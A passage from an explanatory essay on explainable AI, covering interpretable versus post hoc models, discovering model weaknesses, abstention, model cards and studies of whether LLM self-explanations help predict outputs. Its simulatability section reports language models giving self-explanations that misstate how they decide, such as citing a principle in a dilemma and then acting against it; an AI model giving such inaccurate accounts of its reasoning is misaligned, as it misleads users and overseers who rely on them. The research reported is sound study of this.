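In an influential 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew the more radical conclusion that, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can understand directly. Her argument starts from a point that Ribeiro and colleagues concede, that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. If a simple explanation matched the bank's model on every application, the bank could use the explanation as its model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some applicants, who can't tell that it is wrong about them. Rudin also disputes, especially for structured data such as incomes and debts, the common view that interpretable models must be less accurate.

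Defenders of post hoc methods reply that accuracy and explainability are in tension, as Gunning and Aha described. Lundberg and Lee give this tension as a reason for developing SHAP. The reply is strongest for images and text, where the inputs are pixels or words and no short rule is adequate. It is weaker for loans. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on their tabular data ended up quite simple, which would explain why gradients worked better on that data. If so, a bank may lose little accuracy by using a simple model from the start.

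Another objection is that people may not understand an interpretable model in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no reader can understand a linear model with hundreds of significant features. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

Post hoc explanations can also be useful without being exact. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This approximate explanation was enough to make people suspect a problem, which anyone could then confirm in the data. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch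 and Bjerring, 2025) defends such methods against the criticism that they only approximate how a system reaches its results.

How much this criticism matters depends on what someone does with the explanation. A misleading explanation may waste an engineer's afternoon, but it may lead an applicant to spend six months paying off debt. The applicant therefore needs either the actual rule or a result that the bank has checked by running the model.

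Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) address this dispute as a question of policy in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They object that official texts call for explainability without specifying whether a post hoc explanation is enough. They want policymakers to distinguish these explanations, particularly where the risks are high, from *ante hoc* explainability, meaning models that are interpretable from the start. They would also judge an explanation by whether it is clear, concise, complete and true to the model.

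All three authors work for PolyML, a machine learning company, and an appendix presents a new technique for building explainable models. They may therefore gain commercially if regulators turn against post hoc methods, but their central point doesn't depend on that interest. A supervisor who reads that a loan model is "explainable" should know whether the bank can show the rule the model uses or only an approximation of it.

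The supervisor could not judge from the label alone how good the approximation is. Witzel and colleagues include truth to the model among their criteria. For a method like LIME, the bank could measure this by altering a few thousand applications and reporting how often the decisions implied by the explanations differ from the model's decisions.

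## How a system's weaknesses are found and described

Someone who says that a loan model is weak on self-employed applicants is comparing error rates over many cases, so an explanation of one refusal can't support the claim. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) writes the comparison as a formula. A group of cases counts as a weakness if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid S=1] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] + \epsilon$$

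Here $f(X)$ is the model's output for case $X$, $Y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is the penalty for a mistake, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. $S=1$ marks the members of the group, and $\epsilon$ is a chosen margin. If 4% of all approved borrowers default and the margin is two percentage points, the self-employed count as a weakness once more than 6% of them default. The members should also share something a person can describe. The group "everyone who defaulted" has a high error rate, but it doesn't help with the next applicant because no one knows yet whether that applicant will default.

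| Route | Input | Output | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group | Cases with known right answers, sorted into groups | Groups with more errors than average | Small groups, groups nobody thought of, records that mislead |
| Reading the rules | A readable model, or explanations of an unreadable one | Rules that look wrong | Unfaithful explanations, or readers who don't recognise the fault |
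| Confidence and abstention | A confidence score and a cut-off | Cases the model passes to a person | Confident mistakes |
| Model cards and system cards | The developer's tests and judgement | A published statement of limits | Vague statements, missing tests, outdated versions |

### Error rates by group

The bank can sort past loans by the borrower's job, age or region and calculate an error rate for each group. This is easy to do and for a supervisor to check, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly when characteristics are combined. *HiBug2* (2025) gives a formula for the upper limit. Ten characteristics with four possible values each can produce up to 9,765,624 groups, which is almost a thousand for every loan if the bank has 10,000 loans.

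Researchers have therefore written software that searches for groups with high error rates. It typically turns each case into a list of numbers and groups similar cases that the model got wrong, and a person then describes what the cases in each group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such descriptions are correct. They showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The students described where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers tested the model on new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those photographs.

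Only 51% of the descriptions passed. The pass rate was 73% when students saw photographs chosen by a search program called Domino, 49% when another program, PlaneSpot, chose them, and 35% when they were a random selection of the model's errors. Only Domino did significantly better than the random selection. Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs were no more likely to be correct than those that didn't. The three students who saw the same set all agreed on its description only a quarter of the time.

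Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs pick out the failures within a group and leave out the successes. At the bank, a program might return twenty florists who defaulted. A loan officer might then conclude that the model judges florists badly, even though most florists repaid. The officer should check the error rate for all florists, preferably on new loans.

Searching over many groups also produces large differences by chance. To guard against this, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, split the test cases in half, look for patterns in one half, and compare them with the patterns that appear when they shuffle the group labels at random. They report a pattern only if it also appears in the other half, in the same direction and with a gap of at least ten points.

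In a test of this procedure, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, answered 160 questions about linked tables. It got 65% wrong when an answer needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise, and this pattern survived the second check. No pattern survived on samples from two public tests, but this doesn't show that the model had no weaknesses there, because the samples were small and, in simulations, the procedure confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The procedure also did no better than standard statistical tests combined with the same second check.

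The bank needs a large enough sample even when it suspects only one group. Suppose the true default rate is 3% for salaried borrowers and 7% for self-employed ones. The bank would need about 460 borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test, and more if it had searched through many groups first.

An error rate also doesn't identify the cause of the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) combined the search with a type of model that first predicts readable features of an image, then decides using only those features. The software can change one feature and test whether the decision changes. On bird photographs, it recovered known problem groups better than Domino did on the same model. On average, 83% of the ten most typical members of each matched group belonged to the known group, compared with 62% for Domino.

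The known weakness in those photographs was land birds in front of water, yet the model classified about 80% of such birds correctly. Konforti and colleagues traced one set of errors to land birds that the model had misclassified as medium-sized, when medium-sized birds in the data were nearly always water birds. This description is narrower and more useful than "land birds in front of water". The method requires a model of this type and a good set of labelled features, and inspecting examples was the only way the researchers could judge the previously unknown weaknesses it found.

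### The asthma rule

All these methods rely on the recorded outcomes being the right standard. A mid-1990s pneumonia project shows what can happen when they aren't. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

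Another model was less accurate, but it was a list of rules that people could read. One rule said that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

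Measuring accuracy couldn't reveal this fault, because the test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. The hospital needed to predict who would die without that care, and the records only showed who died after receiving it. Even a separate error rate for asthma patients would have looked fine, since most of them survived.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected this, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they decided against using the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received extra care, and the network would have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one number.

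Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and $g$ converts the probability of death into a risk score. $\beta_0$ is the starting score, each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers it, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features. With 46 features and ten pairs, the whole model fits into 56 graphs. It ranked patients slightly better than the other methods they compared it with, including random forests.

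The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before changing anything. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk by Caruana, his team believes the old neural network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the list of rules didn't include them.

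The study is strong evidence that a readable model can expose a fault that tests miss. But someone has to know that asthma is dangerous to recognise the fault in the graphs. No one confirmed what the neural network had learned. The approach is also harder to use with larger models. For a second model, with nearly 4,000 features, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important graphs for each of three patients.

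Something similar could happen at the bank. Suppose its loan officers used to lend to people with a past bankruptcy only if a relative guaranteed the loan, and the bank didn't record the guarantees. Most of these borrowers repaid, so the model treats bankruptcy as a good sign. Tests on old loans would support that inference.

### Looking for shortcuts in an unreadable model

If the bank keeps its neural network, it must rely on post hoc explanations to reveal such patterns. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts that the user doesn't already suspect.

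Researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays and dog photographs: a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on every hand X-ray of a child who hadn't reached puberty. They then trained networks on these images and confirmed that adding the shortcut to a new image changed the prediction more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they also trained networks that didn't use the shortcuts.

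Feature attribution highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and explained images that contained it. An engineer who didn't know about the tag might look only at images without it, and explanations of those images didn't reliably reveal a problem. No attribution method dealt well with the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. The methods also highlighted the tag in networks that didn't use it.

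Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a defective model was 4 without explanations. It fell to 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations raised some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the model. One of the three kinds also lowered the median for a sound model to 3. The defective model's median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned about possible shortcuts and saw explanations based on named concepts, such as "stripes".

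*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon argued that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposed a common way to compare such explanations. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in recordings used to train a model that recognises emotions. The explanations located the coughs well, but they also gave the cough some weight in a model trained on the original recordings, without the added coughs. This weight may have been accurate, because an unfamiliar noise can affect a sound model slightly.

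*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looked for sounds that recurred in a model's explanations. The researchers planted five misleading sounds, and models learned to use four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four, described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Looking for a pattern across many explanations seems better than asking a person to notice it in a few, but the test was small, with only five planted sounds.

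Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found shortcuts in text without such explanations. They studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and their procedure has three main steps:

1. A language model reads training examples and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of the word "never".
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go together with a particular answer in the training data.
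3. A language model edits sentences to remove a pattern without changing the relationship between them, and the researchers check whether the tested model's prediction shifts.

The final step separates patterns in the data from patterns the model uses. Of the ten patterns Ravuru and Srivastava tested, one model relied on nine and another on six, although both were trained on the same data. A similar procedure at the bank could show that the model treats bankruptcy as a good sign, but someone who knew about the guarantees would still have to recognise this as a mistake.

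### Confidence and abstention

A model can also help by declining the cases it is likely to get wrong, as NIST's principle on knowledge limits requires. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should refuse to answer, given the penalties for refusing and for being wrong.

Two measures describe such a model, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines both. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, and *selective risk* is its average loss on those cases. When each error counts as one, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives them as simple counts:

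$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases, $C$ the number of correct answers and $E$ the number of errors. Suppose the bank uses a model to read incomes from 1,000 payslips. It answers 800, makes 24 errors and passes the other 200 to a loan officer. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 24/800, or 3%. If the bank forced it to answer the other 200, it would make 60 more errors. It would then have 84 errors in 1,000 payslips, an error rate of 8.4%.

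The model is good at choosing which payslips to pass on, since it would make errors on 30% of those it chooses. If it had passed on 200 at random, the bank could expect about 67 errors among the remaining 800 instead of 24.

Whether the model should pass on all 200 doubtful payslips depends on how much harm a mistake does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores a correct answer as $1-\tau$, an error as $-\tau$ and a pass as zero, where a higher $\tau$ means that errors matter more. The model would get 140 of the doubtful payslips right and 60 wrong, so answering them would add $140(1-\tau) - 60\tau$ to its score, which is negative when $\tau$ is above 0.7. The bank should therefore let the model pass if a wrong income does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Counting the loan officer's time would make passing less attractive.

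A supplier could advertise the 3% and omit the 80%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) criticises studies that report accuracy only on answered questions, and compares methods at the same coverage. The two figures together still don't show whose cases the model declines. If most of the 200 payslips came from small firms, employees of those firms would wait longer for their loans.

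Results vary a lot between models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested six language models at flagging harmful content, keeping only the half of the cases on which each was most confident. The best model's error rate was 4.4%, compared with 13.6% for a random half. The worst model got 33.2% of its most confident half wrong. The usefulness of a confidence score also depends on the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), having a model check its own answers cut its error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% on one test, but only from 44.4% to 39.5% on another. A bank should therefore measure both figures on its own payslips.

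Abstention wouldn't have protected the asthma patients. The records consistently showed that they survived, so a model trained on those records would have predicted survival with high confidence.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers publish some of these findings in a *model card*, a format that researchers, mostly at Google, proposed in 2019. A model card describes a model's intended uses, its test results for different groups and its known limits. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish *system cards*, which tend to be longer and cover safety tests and the safeguards around a model. Both depend on tests that the developer chose, and a card for one version may be inaccurate for the next.

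A buyer can judge a card by asking what would prove each statement wrong. The examples below are for the bank's loan model.

| Statement in the card | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| "Performance may vary between groups." | Nothing |
| "The model is less reliable for self-employed applicants." | Equal or lower error rates for them, though the card doesn't say how to measure reliability |
| "Of the self-employed borrowers the model rated as safe, 7% defaulted within a year." | A clearly different rate in a new sample under similar conditions |
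| "We have not tested the model on people under 21." | Evidence of such a test |

The last statement describes the tests, not the model, but it shows the bank where to do its own checking. The third is the most useful because it specifies a group, an outcome, a period and a number. If 44 of the bank's 400 such borrowers (11%) default, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large, so the bank has good reason to doubt the card. With only 40 borrowers, the bank would expect about three defaults, and five would be only weak evidence against the card. Repantis and colleagues' result for long chains of lookups would also make a good entry, because they give both error rates and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

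Precise statements can still mislead if they are about the wrong outcome. A card for the pneumonia network could have correctly reported excellent accuracy for asthma patients, so it would also need to describe the intended use precisely. Caruana (2022) notes in lecture slides that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how patients fare with their usual care, while a doctor is deciding what that care should be.

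### Whether testing is enough

There is a good case for meeting DARPA's clause on strengths and weaknesses through testing alone, because a weakness is a matter of how often the model errs, and testing measures that directly. Explanations can make people worse at noticing errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that, for most explanation formats, the more convincing users found the explanations, the worse they became at detecting a language model's wrong answers. The exception was one format that users found helpful and that also made them judge the answers more accurately. Testers can also find shortcuts by editing inputs, as Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure shows.

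The pneumonia study is the best argument on the other side. Anyone who suspected the asthma rule could have confirmed it with a simple test, by adding asthma to a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. The researchers could have run that test on the neural network, but they had no reason to think of it until they read the rule.

The data had only 46 features, so a program could have tested the model by changing each one in turn and printing the results. A doctor would still have had to read the results and spot the odd one, much as Caruana and colleagues did with their graphs. For a small model, such a set of tests is itself a kind of global explanation. Images and text don't come with a short list of features to change, and Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that post hoc explanations often fail to supply one.

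Testing is enough when the records show what the decision-maker needs to know. When past decisions have shaped the records, someone has to examine what the model learned or collect better data. Hospitals can rarely collect that data, because it would be unethical to send asthma patients home to see how many die. The bank, however, could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, accept the losses, and find out how many repay.

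## Whether explanations help an observer predict the next output

The supervisor can learn from a list of weaknesses that the loan model makes more mistakes with self-employed applicants, but not what it will decide about the next one. To study how predictable individual decisions are, researchers ask an observer to predict a model's outputs one at a time. A model is *simulatable* if the observer can do this well. The test for explainability is whether explanations improve the observer's predictions.

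### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In *forward simulation*, the observer predicts the model's output for a new input. A loan officer might study last month's decisions and their explanations, then predict whether the model will approve a new application. In *counterfactual simulation*, the observer sees one input and the model's output, with or without an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered version of that input, called the *counterfactual input*. The officer might read why the model refused an applicant, then predict what it would have decided if the applicant had been in her job for three years.

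The explanation has to be about a different input from the one whose output the observer is predicting. An officer who reads "her debts were too high" doesn't need to understand the model to work out that it refused her. Researchers call this *leakage*, because the explanation reveals the answer.

The test suggested earlier for the bank, in which officers had to predict 45 of 50 decisions correctly, would show whether they can anticipate the model. It wouldn't show whether the explanations helped. Loan officers know a lot about credit, and they might get 44 right from the files alone. Researchers therefore also measure the observer's accuracy without explanations and subtract it:

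$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

Here the gain would be two percentage points (90% − 88%). The supervisor would care about the 90%, but a bank deciding whether to pay for explanation software should look at the gain.

Hase and Bansal (2020) describe their tests with people in *Evaluating Explainable AI* as the first to isolate the effect of explanations in this way. They used text and tabular data, tried both kinds of simulation, and compared five methods. These were LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction; Decision Boundary, which shows how the input would have to change to flip the prediction; a Prototype model, which compares the input with typical examples; and a combination of the other four.

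Hase and Bansal found clear evidence in very few cases that explanations helped people predict a model's output. LIME helped with tabular data, and the Prototype model helped in counterfactual tests. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

### A test of 18 language models

Language models brought a new kind of explanation, the *self-explanation*, which a user can get just by asking the model why it gave an answer. A self-explanation is easy to read, but the model generates it like any other text, so it may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

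Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether self-explanations have predictive value anyway. They studied 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all released in 2025. The questions came from seven public datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups. Every question had two possible answers. For each of 7,000 pairs of questions, the test went like this:

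1. The model under test read a record, such as a description of a patient, and gave an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers chose a second record from the same dataset. Outside the moral dilemmas, which needed a separate method, it differed from the first in at most two features.
3. Another language model, the *predictor*, saw both records and the answer to the first. It predicted the tested model's answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it.
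4. The researchers ran the tested model on the second record and checked the predictions.

Five predictors did this for each pair, and Mayne and colleagues averaged the results. They also adjusted the gain for how much room there was to improve. The *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG) is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

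An NSG of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they made no difference overall, and a negative value means that they reduced accuracy. Suppose explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%. The gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30. The explanations cut the number of errors by 30%, but 14 in every 100 predictions are still wrong.

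The same six-point gain would give an NSG of only 0.12 if the observer had started at 50%. When the observer's starting accuracy is close to 100%, one more correct answer can change the NSG sharply. An observer who goes from 98 to 99 correct answers out of 100 scores 0.50.

Each of the 18 models produced explanations that helped on average. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

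| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
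| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models gave the least useful explanations. Among the larger commercial models, size made no clear difference, and letting a model reason longer before answering helped little or not at all.

The scores also depend on which model is the predictor. The strongest predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of about 23%. The weakest, Qwen3-32B, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of about 34%. The stronger predictor gained less from the same explanations because it could already predict more without them. A bank can compare two suppliers' NSG figures only if both used the same predictors and the same questions.

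Some of the improvement came from correcting the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often a small difference between two records would change the answer. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the tested model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit, but telling the predictors that answers usually stay the same might also have corrected some of these errors, without any information about how the model decides.

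### How much comes from the model's self-knowledge

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation of an answer would help, regardless of who wrote it. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They limited this comparison to the top three models in each family.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference (points) |
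|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, and the differences are larger than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. They also see some of this advantage in the Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering, so access to written reasoning can't fully explain it.

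In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short tenure, while Claude's mentioned her low pay, junior position, age and education. The employee in the second record had been there longer and had more education, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they read the tested model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

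Still, the table shows that between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained when the explanation was written by a different model, which had no access to the computation behind the answer. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from a reasonable account of why *some* model would give this answer, and only a small part from the answering model's information about itself.

### When explanations mislead everyone

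Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 6% to 9% of cases for most of the models they list, and in 15.1% for the smallest. This definition can include cases in which the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation, so the percentages don't measure how often an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

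These errors are far from independent. If five predictors each had an independent 18% chance of being wrong, all five would be wrong in about one case in 5,000. For GPT-5.2, all five were wrong in about one case in 13. Asking several observers and trusting their agreement would not have caught these cases.

The clearest example comes from the moral dilemmas. In one, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the two groups, so that staying on course would kill the women. A reader who believed the explanation would predict that GPT-5.2 would stay on course again, but it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

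The other datasets don't support the idea that models generally hide their use of sensitive characteristics. In the income data, misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not the two records differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when the records differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. The models may instead have difficulty describing how they weigh the features that matter to the task.

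Results varied a lot between datasets. The average NSG was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so an observer would have predicted its outputs better without its explanations.

Some errors also arise because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly to find each one's most common answer to every question. A predictor that knew all of these answers would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, with about 6% of its predictions wrong, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, with about 3% wrong. Randomness therefore explains some of the errors, but most have other causes.

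### People as observers

That experiment did not test human observers like the supervisor and the loan officers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models on general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question, the yes-or-no answer of a "robot" (in fact GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They had to predict the robot's answer to the follow-up, regardless of what they thought the right answer was, first without the robot's explanation and then with it.

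The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference that small could be due to chance, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample is too small to detect small effects well. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers' written comments help to explain why. Explanations worked when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict the robot's answer about whether schools guarantee lunch to everyone. Explanations failed when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered. Some led volunteers to abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one, because they contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the answer. For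 example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the robot would judge police officers' work dangerous.

Language models gained far more than people from the explanations. Hong and Roth used two models as judges, and accuracy rose on average by about 31 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. The comparison is inexact because these averages cover explanations from three models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. The judges also had to decide whether they had enough information to infer an answer, so explanations may have improved their scores partly by making them more likely to guess.

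On the questions that both answered, the language-model judge made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement. That is a serious problem for using language models in place of people in such tests. Mayne and colleagues' results show what a language model can learn from an explanation, and a loan officer may learn much less.

### Which form of explanation helps

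A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. The researchers built 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage, and asked GPT-5 mini to predict a model's answer to the second question. For the attributions, they changed parts of the passage, recorded which changes most affected the answer to the first question, and inserted the most influential part into a fixed sentence.

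| What the judge read | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Sentence and word together | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The influential parts, reworded fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's justification after it had answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |

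The ranges cover the three models. Single words didn't help on their own because they lacked the context of a sentence. Fluent rewording didn't help either. It had to fit into one concise sentence and may have lost details the judge needed.

Step-by-step reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, performed much better. Part of its advantage may come from leakage. In one example, the second question was when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the judge then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That fact about the passage would have helped the judge predict the response of any careful reader.

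Hong and Roth tested this by giving the judge one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama 3 8B's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama, which fits what Mayne and colleagues found when they swapped explanations.

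The result for chains of thought doesn't hold in every setting. In Hong and Roth's general-knowledge test, explanations written after the answer were about as useful as chains of thought. When Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen 3 models, the explanation addressed to the user was consistently more helpful and much shorter, averaging 135 words against 722 for the chain of thought. A bank can't assume that the longest record of a model's reasoning will best predict its next answer.

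The study by Lukassen and colleagues included a similar test of prose based on SHAP values, using a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. The judges always saw the SHAP values themselves, so the experiment measured only what the prose added.

In the counterfactual test, the researchers changed the three most influential features of each of 60 forecasts. The judges predicted whether the new forecast would be higher, lower or about the same. They were right 53.3% of the time without the prose and 57.9% with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was so small that the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a doubling of the odds of a correct prediction.

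A second test asked the judges to estimate how large the error in a forecast was. As a placebo, some judges read a text about the wrong week. Accuracy was 45.0% with no text, 45.8% with the wrong text and 47.9% with the right one, and these differences were not significant. Average confidence was 3.81, 3.90 and 3.95 out of 5, respectively. Both texts raised confidence, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the sizes of the two increases, so the judges seem to have responded more to having an explanation than to its content.

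In another test, the researchers corrupted the input data to make some forecasts unreliable. The judges spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without the prose and 15% with it, because the prose described the corrupted data as though nothing were wrong.

### What the choice of follow-up questions decides

The choice of counterfactual inputs can affect the results of a simulation test more than the explanations do. In Hong and Roth's study, volunteers' accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on how the researchers built the follow-up questions. The explanations did not raise accuracy by more than six points on any type of question.

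The easiest follow-ups changed a quantity, for example from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?". The hardest changed an assumption behind the question, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. The types of question on which explanations helped most also differed between the weaker and the stronger language-model judge. A supplier that wanted a flattering score could try several sets of questions and report the best one.

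The follow-up question can be too different from the original for the explanation to be relevant. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from earlier research, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation didn't mention. A wrong prediction here is weak evidence about the quality of the explanation.

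They can also be too unrealistic. Inserting random words or letting a language model edit the record freely may produce a patient whose details contradict each other. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using only real records. When they allowed the two records to differ in up to three and then up to five features, the NSG for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily. An explanation of one decision is a better guide to similar cases than to distant ones. This gives an officer another reason not to use the applicant's refusal letter to predict the result for the man with ten years in his job, who may also differ from her in income, age and loan size.

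### Simulators that bypass the explanation

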